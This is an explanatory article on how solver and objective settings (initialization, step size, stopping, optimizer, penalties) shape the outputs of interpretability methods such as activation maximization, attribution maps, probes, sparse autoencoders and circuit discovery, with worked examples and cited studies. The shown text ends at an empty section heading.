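# Hyperparameter sensitivity of optimization-based interpretability methods

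## What are these methods, and what must their user choose?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Training sets its parameters, of which a large network has billions. When the network processes an image or a sentence, each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives and passes them on. A layer is made up of small computing elements called units, or neurons, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, but hardly anyone can understand them in that form, so researchers run a second computation that condenses them into something a person can look at, such as a picture, a heatmap or a diagram.

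That second computation is often an optimization. It starts from an initial guess and repeatedly changes it a little in the direction that improves a numerical objective fastest, which is given by the gradient. Other methods average over random samples or train a small model. In every case the user must decide beforehand where to start, how large each step should be, when to stop and what to penalize. These values are called hyperparameters, or settings for short. A configuration is one complete set of them, including the seed, which is the number that fixes a run's random choices.

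In *SAM*, a study of heatmaps for image classifiers, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) write an explanation as a function A(f, x, H) of the network f, the image x and the settings H. The user wants to learn about f, but the explanation also depends on H. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives a simple example in which the explanation does not depend on H. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the input is (w₁, w₂), so the explanation consists of the model's own parameters, and any change in them changes the explanation. A tool for debugging a model needs that kind of dependence, but in real networks it is rarely so direct.

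### The five families

Activation maximization shows what a unit responds to by constructing an input that makes it respond as strongly as possible. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced it as a search for the input x that maximizes the unit's activation h(x) among all inputs of a fixed norm, ‖x‖ = ρ. Without this constraint, a unit that sums weighted pixels would respond ever more strongly as the pixel values grew. For such a unit in the first layer, the solution can be written down directly and is proportional to the unit's weights. Units in deeper layers require a search. Erhan and colleagues started with random pixel values between 0 and 1, then repeatedly took a step along the gradient and rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset's images, until the activation stopped rising much.

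They named two hyperparameters, the learning rate (the step size) and the stopping criterion. Later work added more. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, whose title became another common name for these pictures, found that optimizing without constraints fills the image with meaningless fine-grained noise. They therefore shifted, rescaled and rotated the image slightly at random before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes could grow. Their standard recipe was 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. They also had to choose a target, which could be one neuron, a whole channel (the same detector at every position in the image) or the score for a class. A reader uses the finished picture to conclude something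 like "this unit detects dog fur".

Attribution methods score the parts of a real input. For an image, the result is a heatmap with one number per pixel. The plain gradient is one such map, but it is usually noisy. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank "baseline" image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Other methods hide parts of the image. One slides a patch across it, covering one square at a time, and records how far the network's confidence falls. LIME grays out random sets of small regions, called superpixels, and estimates each region's contribution from the network's outputs.

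A learned mask, finally, is an attribution map that comes from a full optimization. In the version Bansal and colleagues tested, each pixel has a mask value m between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (blur it), and the search minimizes

λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂TV(m) + f(the partly blurred image).

The weight λ₁ keeps the blurred area small and λ₂ keeps the mask smooth. The last term is the network's remaining confidence in the class, averaged over small random shifts. Where the finished mask is high, the reader concludes, lies the evidence the network used: it called this a matchstick because of the flame. (Attribution can also score training examples, or components inside the network, in place of pixels.)

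Probes test whether a layer contains information about a chosen property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers that can be placed at many points of a network without disturbing it. The researcher runs examples labeled for the property through the network, records the activations h of one layer, and trains a small classifier on them. In the linear case, the classifier is softmax(Wh + b), which converts a weighted sum of activations into probabilities for the labels. Training changes only W and b. The researcher then reports the error rate on fresh examples, and sometimes W itself, which gives a direction in activation space. A low error rate is evidence that the layer contains information about the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that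 it does not show whether the network uses that information.

Even with this simple probe, the user must make choices. The early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce a few million activations per image, enough to make a single probe gigabytes in size. Alain and Bengio therefore trained their probes on a fixed random subset of the activations. For another classifier, ResNet-50, they pooled the activations over image positions.

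Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of description. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better ones. It is a small network that receives an activation vector h and computes a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. From z it rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, called features, each weighted by its entry in z. With ĥ for the rebuilt vector, training in the standard form minimizes

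‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

so that λ sets the price of activity. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise training could shrink the entries of z and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. A popular variant, the Top-k SAE, drops λ and keeps only the k largest entries; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as common values. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active, give it a name, and conclude that the model represents, say, river banks separately from investment banks.

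Circuit methods treat a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which transform it at each word. The edges carry the output of one node to the input of another. A circuit is a small subset of this graph that supposedly carries out one behavior. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still the field's standard test model, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges among its components.

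*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes the usual way to find a circuit. The researcher picks a task, such as completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with "Mary", and pairs every prompt with a corrupted version, for instance one with other names. The researcher then patches one edge at a time, replacing its activation with the one from the corrupted run, and measures how the output changes, for example in the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". Doing this exactly for every edge takes a lot of compute, so edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each edge's gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted activations. The researcher averages these estimates over prompts and keeps the edges with the highest scores. Another group of methods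 uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the edges, much like the image masks above. Both approaches produce a list of edges, and the researcher concludes that these components perform the task. Méloux and colleagues add that a circuit therefore depends on the estimation pipeline as well as on the model.

### Solver settings and objective settings

These methods have two kinds of settings, and the learned mask has both. Its step size is a solver setting, which affects only how the search moves. If the search always ended at the single best mask, every workable step size would give the same map. Its blur radius is an objective setting, which changes the question the method answers, because it defines what hiding a pixel means. A light blur may leave a matchstick recognizable where a heavy one does not, so the smallest sufficient mask can differ between the two, and both maps can be right.

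The distinction between solver settings and the objective also applies to methods that only average. In SmoothGrad, the map approaches a fixed limit as the number N of noisy copies grows, so N is a solver setting. That limit depends on the noise width σ, so σ is part of the objective.

| Family | Solver settings | Objective settings |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximization | random start and the typical size of its values; step size; number of steps; optimizer | target (neuron, channel, class score); image size ρ; smoothness penalties; range of random shifts and rotations |
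| Attribution by averaging or hiding | number of noisy copies, random maskings or points along the line; seed | noise width; baseline image; patch size and fill color; number of superpixels |
| Attribution by learned mask | starting mask; step size; number of steps; optimizer | penalty weights; blur radius; mask resolution; range of random shifts |
| Probes | starting weights; learning rate; number of steps; order of examples | layer; labels; linear or larger classifier; weight penalty; choice of activations |
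| Sparse autoencoders | starting weights; learning rate; number of steps; order of data | λ or k; number of features; variant; layer; training text |
| Circuits | exact or approximate edge scores; for learned masks, also start, learning rate and number of steps | prompts; type of corruption; replacement value; output measure; size threshold |

According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), explanations should ideally be insensitive to the hyperparameters behind them. This is the right demand for solver settings. If two step sizes give different maps, at least one search has not finished, or the objective has several local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. The demand is too strict for objective settings, because changing them changes the question, and a different question may deserve a different answer. But this justifies the difference only if the user can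 say why one question is the right one. Knowing that both explanations are correct does not help a user who gets different ones from noise widths of 0.1 and 0.3 and has no reason to prefer either width.

Linear probes are easy to optimize. Alain and Bengio note that training one is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The best probe is therefore well defined, and an approximation to it is acceptable, at least when the aim is a better intuition about the model.

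The number of steps is harder to classify. In theory it is a solver setting, because further steps change nothing once a search has converged. But many searches stop before then. Olah and colleagues observed that their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, because the search was still moving very slowly. The result of such a search is the best image it can reach from its starting point in 2,560 steps, so the step count and step size become part of the question being asked. They were similarly unsure about searching in frequency coordinates instead of pixels. This change leaves every optimum where it was, but they could not tell whether it only sped up the search or led it to a different optimum.

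Seeds also need care because they control different things in different methods. In a learned mask, the seed can set the starting point. In LIME, it determines which superpixels to hide. In Mahale's circuit experiments, it determines which prompts are used, so two seeds give two samples of data.

### Measuring how alike two results are

The choice of similarity measure depends on the form of the output. A common measure for heatmaps is the Spearman rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank and then correlates the ranks. It is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order, near 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other. For example, if three pixels score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in one map and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in another, the correlation is 1, although the second map looks much flatter. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is closer to what a person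 would notice. It compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images window by window, and reaches 1 only when they are identical. Shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would not change the Spearman correlation but would generally change the SSIM. Bansal and colleagues report both, along with a third measure based on the directions of edges in the maps.

Probe weights and SAE features are directions, and researchers usually compare them by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. Features in two SAEs have no shared numbering, so a comparison has to start by pairing them. Barez and colleagues describe one way to do this, Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

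Méloux and colleagues compare circuits, which are sets of edges, using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also uses it. If two circuits of 20 edges share 10, together they contain 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 different edges, so the index is 10/30, or 0.33. Readers may take 0.33 to mean less agreement than there is, since half of each circuit's edges are also in the other. Chance agreement is also very low. By a formula in Mahale's paper, two random 20-edge sets from the graph of GPT-2 small would score about 0.0003. Differences in size lower the index too, so a 20-edge circuit contained in a 200-edge circuit scores only 0.1. Mahale also uses 1 minus the index as a distance, which is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits that share no edges.

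### Output, score and conclusion

When a user changes a setting and reruns a method, three things may change: the raw output (the heatmap's pixels, the features' directions or the circuit's edges), its benchmark score, and the conclusion a reader draws from it. One benchmark for heatmaps is the deletion test, which blanks out pixels from most to least important and tracks how quickly the network's confidence falls. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues count how often the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. This measures faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects what the network computes.

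An explanation and its score can change independently. Bansal and colleagues point out that two heatmaps can differ pixel by pixel and get the same accuracy score. In their tests, the reverse also happened. Changing the width of a sliding patch by one pixel left the maps almost identical but changed the scores for locating the object by about 10 percent of their mean. A summary of scores can therefore miss changes in the explanations. Barez and colleagues propose to measure hyperparameter sensitivity as the largest result minus the smallest, divided by the average, so that accuracies of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 give 0.13. Applied to benchmark scores, this formula would give zero for a method that produced a completely different circuit each time, as long as all the circuits scored the same.

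Conclusions are less detailed than the outputs they are drawn from, so they sometimes stay the same when the outputs change. Two circuits that share no edges can both support the conclusion that the late layers perform the computation. But a modest shift in a heatmap, from a tumor to a label in the corner of the X-ray, would reverse a doctor's interpretation.

The difference matters most when explanations serve as evidence in an audit, since the people who rely on the audit will usually see the conclusion and not the runs behind it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system", and circuits are one candidate for its technical content. Mahale tested whether two competent analysts using the same model and tool would file compatible statements. A fixed program translated each circuit into a standard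 sentence about where in the model the behavior sits and how many components it involves. All the configurations had precedent in published code, yet the sentence differed for 73.2 percent of pairs. Of the two most common versions, one placed the behavior in the early layers and the other in the late layers. The test covered one small model on one task, and the figure could well be different for a large model. Whatever the exact figure, a provider who can choose among thousands of defensible configurations and has to report only one can file the most reassuring account without falsifying anything.

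## Why can two runs of the same method disagree?

Explanation methods that search for an answer nearly all repeat the same rule. If x(t) is the guess after t steps and a(x) is the objective, the next guess is

x(t+1) = x(t) + η∇a(x(t)),

where η is the step size and ∇a is the gradient. This version climbs, as activation maximization does. A method that minimizes a loss, such as probe training, subtracts the gradient instead. Every solver setting has a place in the rule. The start is x(0), the number of steps is the t at which the user stops, and the optimizer determines what happens to the gradient before it is added. Whether any of them changes the answer depends mostly on the shape of the objective.

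### One optimum

The function a(x) = −(x − 1)² has a single peak at x = 1. Its gradient is −2(x − 1), so each step of gradient ascent with step size η multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − 2η. At a step size of 0.1, the factor is 0.8, and almost none of the starting distance remains after 50 steps. At 0.01, the factor is 0.98, and 36 percent remains after the same number of steps. Two runs that started 2 apart are then still 0.73 apart, although both are converging to the same point. Above a step size of 1, the search overshoots the peak by more each time and diverges.

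The simplest case is a convex loss, where a straight line between two points on the loss's graph never passes below the graph. Such a loss has no local minimum that is worse than the best one. (For maximization, the equivalent is a concave objective.) In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) say that the optimizer affects only the speed of convergence in this case. They argue that machine learning researchers have wrongly assumed the same of neural networks.

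### Two optima

A unit's activation, seen as a function of the input image, is in general not convex. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, accordingly describe gradient ascent as an attempt to find a local maximum. An "image" with a single pixel is enough to show the consequences. Let its activation be

a(x) = −(x² − 1)² + 0.3x.

This curve has a higher peak near x = 1.04 and a lower one near x = −0.96, with a low point between them near −0.075. The gradient, −4x³ + 4x + 0.3, points away from the low point on both sides, so with small steps, every start to the right of −0.075 leads to the higher peak and every start to the left leads to the lower one. The set of starts that lead to a given optimum is called its basin of attraction, or basin.

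Now suppose the starting point for each seed comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. The initialization scale is the typical size of the draws.

| Initialization scale | Runs that end at the lower peak | Chance that two seeds agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0% | about 100% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 65% |
| 1 | 47% | 50% |

With an initialization scale of 0.01, a hundred seeds will all give the same answer because every run starts in the same basin. A researcher who sees this agreement may well report that the unit has one preferred input. If the same narrow distribution were centered at −0.2, all hundred runs would reach the lower peak instead. Even at a scale of 0.1, five seeds would all reach the higher peak 28 percent of the time, so a handful of matching runs is weak evidence that there is only one peak.

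Step size can also decide the outcome. At x = −2 the gradient is 24.3. With a step size of 0.01, the search moves to −1.76 and continues to the lower peak. With a step size of 0.1, it jumps past the low point to 0.43 and ends at the higher peak. At a step size of 0.1, a run started at −1.5 stays on the left, while one started at −2.5 overshoots to 2.78, then to −4.67, and diverges. The basins therefore depend on the step size as well as the objective.

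When steps are large, the boundaries between basins can become extremely complicated. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, studied the loss ½(uv − y)², where the search adjusts both u and v. If y = 1, then (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss. For almost every start, they derived a critical step size below which the search reaches zero loss and above which it does not. Near that value, starts from an arbitrarily small region can lead to zero-loss solutions of very different sizes, or to (0, 0), where the loss is not zero, so knowing the start more precisely does not make the outcome predictable. Smaller steps behaved stably. The proofs cover only matrix factorization, but Liang and Montúfar also observed the effect in deep networks trained on real data. Someone who speeds up a search by raising the step size until just before it diverges is working near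 the critical value, where the outcome is unpredictable.

### A flat set of equally good answers

Some objectives have a whole line of equally good solutions. For example, a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, trained on a single example with inputs (1, 2) and target 1, has the squared loss (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)². Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 brings this loss to zero. The loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a worse solution, but it can end at any point on the line.

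The gradient here is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move along that direction. From (0, 0) it ends at (0.2, 0.4), and from (1, 1) it ends at (0.6, 0.2). Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show more generally, in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, that for linear models with losses of this type, gradient descent converges to the perfect answer nearest its start. As long as the search converges, neither the step size nor the random choice of examples at each step changes the result. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one, doesn't change it either if the search starts at zero.

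However, the part of the starting point that lies along the line stays in the answer, because the gradient in that direction is zero. Random starts at a scale of 0.01 give answers that differ by about 0.01, and starts at a scale of 1 give answers that differ by about 1, no matter how many more steps are run. A penalty of ½λ‖w‖² shrinks the leftover part, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step. How much of it remains depends on the product of the penalty weight λ, the step size η and the number of steps.

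*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much initialization still affects a real network after training. The study trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, at 25 initialization scales with ten seeds each. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, and a low learning rate, accuracy on the training images exceeded 99.5 percent at every scale, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. Extending the training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left this gap essentially unchanged. Using a learning rate ten times as high and an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared length of the weights) reduced the gap to 0.3 points. With the optimizer Adam, the gap was 4.3 points, even at the low learning rate and without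 a penalty. The two-weight example would suggest this pattern, although a deep network is not a linear model. The study compared accuracies, so the 0.3-point gap does not show that the networks had learned the same function.

### Stopping early as a hidden penalty

In the example with two peaks, a run that starts at 0 with a step size of 0.01 has reached only 0.036 after ten steps, which is not a peak. It needs well over a hundred steps to get close to 1.04. For least squares regression, where a linear model minimizes squared errors, the result of stopping before a peak can be described exactly.

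Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, analyzed gradient descent from zero in the limit of very small steps, where all that matters is the time t, the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Let s stand for how strongly the inputs vary along some direction in the data. At time t, the fit along that direction has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of its final value. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error and then solves the problem completely, reaches a fraction s/(s + λ). The two are similar when λ = 1/t:

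| Variation s of the inputs | Stopped at t = 10 | Ridge with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |

Early stopping and ridge regression both fit the strong directions and mostly leave out the weak ones. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. They also showed that each early-stopped answer exactly solves a least squares problem with a particular quadratic penalty that is strongest in the weak directions. When a search stops early, the step count is therefore an objective setting, because it determines the strength of this penalty. Halving the step size while doubling the number of steps leaves the penalty about the same, but halving the step size alone makes it stronger. If the search starts somewhere other than zero, the penalty pulls the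 weights toward that starting point.

The relation is looser outside least squares. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a version for all smooth convex losses. When λ is matched to the stopping time, the angle between the stopped and penalized solutions is at most 45 degrees, and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. These are worst-case limits, but 45 degrees is a cosine similarity of only 0.71, which would be a large difference between two directions that supposedly represent the same concept. Adding an explicit penalty to the objective and running the search to convergence is safer. For least squares, this need not reduce accuracy, because early stopping no longer helps once the ridge penalty is strong enough (*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares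 Regression*, 2024).

### When there is no finite optimum

Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear probe is a convex problem, but convexity does not guarantee that a best probe exists. A common way to train a probe with two labels is logistic regression, whose loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the probe's score for that example, counted as positive if the example falls on the correct side. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector w puts every training example on its correct side, as is usually possible when the probe has more dimensions than there are examples. Doubling w then doubles every m and lowers the loss. Since this can be repeated indefinitely, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, and the weights grow without limit.

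They do settle in direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights after t steps have the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays within fixed bounds for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which places the boundary between the two labels as far as possible from the closest examples. As the weights grow, the loss on distant examples vanishes much faster than the loss on close ones, so in the end only the close ones contribute to the gradient. Researchers call such a preference, which comes from the algorithm and appears nowhere in the objective, an implicit bias. Neither the start nor the step size affects the final direction, provided the steps are small enough for the search to converge. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends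 the result to large constant steps.

The probe's direction settles very slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t after t steps. The logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves the error, while the loss falls about a thousandfold. A training loss close to zero is therefore poor evidence that the direction has stopped moving. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that no other loss in a broad family makes the direction converge faster with a fixed step size.

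As the weight vector grows longer, the model's predictions become more confident, including the wrong ones. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and the end, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, while its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Two researchers could therefore stop training at very different points if one watched the loss and the other watched the error rate. An L2 penalty removes this problem because, as Wu and colleagues note, a convex loss with any positive penalty weight has a single, finite minimizer.

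### Optimizers with different geometry

Gradient descent takes long steps where the gradient is large. Adam divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient, so all coordinates move at similar speeds. When every step uses the whole dataset, Adam behaves much like a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In the example with two peaks, starting at −2 with a step size of 0.1, this sign rule moves exactly 0.1 at each step and ends up hovering around the lower peak, while plain gradient ascent ended at the higher one.

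In the flat-line example, the sign rule raises both weights equally. If its steps shrink toward the end, it goes from (0, 0) to (0.33, 0.33), whereas gradient descent reached (0.2, 0.4). Both pairs of weights fit the training example perfectly. But anyone who reads the weights as an explanation will conclude from the sign rule's result that the two inputs count equally, and from gradient descent's that the second counts twice as much as the first.

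Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that a similar split occurs in logistic regression. Gradient descent converges to the weight direction with the largest margin for a given Euclidean length, while Adam converges to the one with the largest margin for a given size of the largest entry, which favors many entries of equal magnitude. For one example with inputs (1, 10), the two directions are (1, 10) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.77, and more training does not bring them together.

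The proof leaves out a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. In theory, the gradients become smaller than this constant after enough steps, and Adam then turns toward the gradient descent solution. Zhang and colleagues consider their version more realistic because hardly anyone trains for that long. Batch size can also change the result. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the gradient descent direction with one example per step, but not with all examples per step. Batch size does not change the final direction of gradient descent, but such independence from most solver settings is unusual. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current position, reaches different points on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 with different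 step sizes.

For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four types of network to forecast how strongly stock prices would fluctuate, using SGD, Adam and Muon, an optimizer designed for weight matrices. They gave the networks identical starting weights and the same data order to isolate the optimizer's effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions of networks trained with different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those of repeated runs with one optimizer. Yet the typical size of the forecast errors differed by less than 0.7 percent. Attribution scores also differed. In one type of network, Adam led to more weight on recent days, and Muon to more weight on a band of days further back. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because this forecasting task is noisy and many different functions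 can perform it about equally well. However, a probe or an SAE is also a trained model, and its user often has only a similar error figure to judge it by.

### What theory predicts for each method

Methods that only average should be the least sensitive to solver settings. SmoothGrad averages gradients over N noisy copies of the input, and the random difference between runs with different seeds shrinks like 1/√N, so using four times as many copies halves it. For methods that search for an optimum, the expected sensitivity depends on the shape of the objective.

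| Method | Shape of the objective | Prediction for converged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with an L2 penalty | convex, one optimum | same answer for every start, workable step size and optimizer |
| Linear probe without a penalty, separable data | convex, no finite optimum | length never settles; direction settles slowly and depends on the optimizer |
| Activation maximization | non-convex | any solver setting can change the result |
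| Learned masks, for images or circuits | non-convex, since the network is part of the objective | any solver setting can change the result |
| Sparse autoencoder | non-convex, possibly with many equally good answers | any solver setting can change the features, even at equal loss |

We know from theory that runs of the non-convex methods can disagree, but not how often or by how much. Two local maxima of a real unit's activation might be pictures of the same dog's head in different positions, or of unrelated things. Adding a penalty does not guarantee agreement, because several optima can remain.

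SAEs have both difficulties. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyzed SAEs under the favorable assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Their smallest example has two true features and two SAE units. One unit responds to both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other never responds. The loss is far from its minimum, but the gradient is zero, so training stops there. They also found that when an SAE has more units than there are true features, some solutions reach essentially zero reconstruction loss without recovering any true feature. A user therefore cannot tell from a low reconstruction loss which of two SAEs, if either, has found the right features.

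## Do activation-maximization images depend on where the search starts?

The earliest evidence suggested that the images hardly depend on where the search starts. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit in small networks of two types, some trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and others on 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs. For a given third-layer unit, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close to one another. This surprised the researchers, because a third-layer unit's activation is a highly non-convex function of the image. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or such units tend to have a single dominant peak.

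The nine searches started from fairly similar images. Because every pixel began at a random value between 0 and 1, any two starting images have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, whereas two images of noise centered on zero would have a similarity near 0. All nine searches therefore started in the same part of image space, and, as in the earlier example with two peaks, their agreement does not rule out a second peak. Even with more varied starts, if one start in ten led to a second peak, nine runs would have a 39 percent chance of missing it.

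When Erhan and colleagues moved from patches of 12 × 12 pixels to patches of 20 × 20, the search no longer converged to a single optimum. They suspected that the method had worked only because digits and tiny patches are so simple. A typical modern classifier sorts images into a thousand classes, and each image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, or about 150,000 numbers, compared with 144 for a 12 × 12 patch. The activation of one of its units can therefore have far more separate peaks.

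For units with several optima, Erhan and colleagues proposed averaging the images, showing all of them, or keeping the one with the highest activation. They kept only the highest for most of their own pictures, so readers can't tell from these pictures whether the other eight runs produced similar images.

### Looking for several answers on purpose

Some units have to respond to more than one kind of picture. A classifier's "grocery store" unit, for example, has to respond to both rows of fruit and a storefront. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call these kinds of picture the unit's facets, and they used different starting images to find them. For each class, they took the roughly 1,300 training images and recorded each image's activations in a late layer of the classifier. They compressed these activations to two dimensions, sorted the images into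 ten clusters, and averaged the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster. They then ran ten otherwise identical searches, each starting from one of these blurry averages.

The resulting pictures differed in much more than detail. For "movie theater", some showed rows of seats and others showed the facade by day or by night. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, but from the third layer on the differences grew, first in color and pose and later in the type of object. (The published examples are hand-picked.)

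Nguyen and colleagues also blended pairs of real photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started a search from each blend. Most searches ended at one facet or the other rather than at a mixture, as expected if a boundary separates two basins. Some facets were reached even from distant starting points. Searches that started from stuffed or cut-open peppers ended at whole peppers, possibly because whole peppers are much more common and so have a larger basin. If that is right, the share of runs that reach a facet measures the size of its basin, which may not match how strongly the unit responds to it.

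The evidence is mixed on how much activation-maximization images depend on where the search starts. For class units, the search usually stayed near its starting image, so some of the color and layout probably comes from that image. A picture started from an average of green peppers, for example, may be green because of the start and not because of the unit. But the search could also move away from an unsuitable start. For the "ostrich" unit, a search that started from an average of photographs of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes produced ostriches. A more basic limit is that the method cannot show how many facets a unit has, since the user chooses the number of clusters and gets one picture for each.

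In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues took a different route, optimizing several images at once and rewarding them for being different. For each image p, they computed a matrix G with the entries

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) aⱼ(x, y),

where aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y) and the sum runs over all positions. An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are, so the matrix describes texture and style more than layout. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of images,

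C = −Σ (G_p · G_q) / (‖G_p‖ ‖G_q‖), over all p ≠ q,

and the search maximizes it together with the activation.

A single image can mislead about what a unit detects. For one of their units, the ordinary search produced a picture with eyes and only downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur. For another unit, the diversity term produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

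The diversity term can also create differences of its own. Olah and colleagues warn that it sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes. The term's weight is a setting of the objective, and no single value suits every unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which used such pictures for many networks, found fixed values unsuitable, so it searched for a workable weight, starting at 1 and multiplying by ten.

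Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, gave a rule for choosing the weight. They optimized a batch of images x₁ to xₙ by maximizing

Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where yᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, P(xᵢ) is the image's probability under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images, measured by the activations they cause in the preceding layer. The last term contains the distance between the two most similar images. An average distance would not work as well, because two tight clusters far apart would already score highly. Cadena and colleagues doubled λ repeatedly from 0.02 to 20.48 and kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90 percent of the maximum.

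They first tried the method on a simulated brain cell whose behavior they knew. A complex cell, found in the visual cortex, responds to stripes of a certain orientation and width almost regardless of their position. Their simulated cell was slightly imperfect. Its response was highest at one position but stayed above 80 percent of that maximum at all others. Without the distance term, four of six searches from random noise ended at the same image. A researcher who relied on this agreement would conclude that the cell detects stripes in one exact position and miss its most important property, its tolerance to changes in position. With λ = 2, the six images spread evenly over all positions.

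For the 256 units of one fairly early layer in VGG-19, an image classifier, the distance term raised the smallest distance between two images by a factor of 2 to 100 while reducing the activation by at most 10 percent. A network with the same architecture but random weights allowed much less variety, which shows that the variety depends on what VGG-19 learned and not only on the distance term.

Neuroscientists have since adapted the idea. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes searches that start from 20 noisy copies of a neuron's best image and push them apart, penalizing any copy that elicits less than 85 percent of the best image's response. Because all the copies start near the same peak, this version should map the area around it well but could miss a separate peak.

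### Repeated runs in recent work

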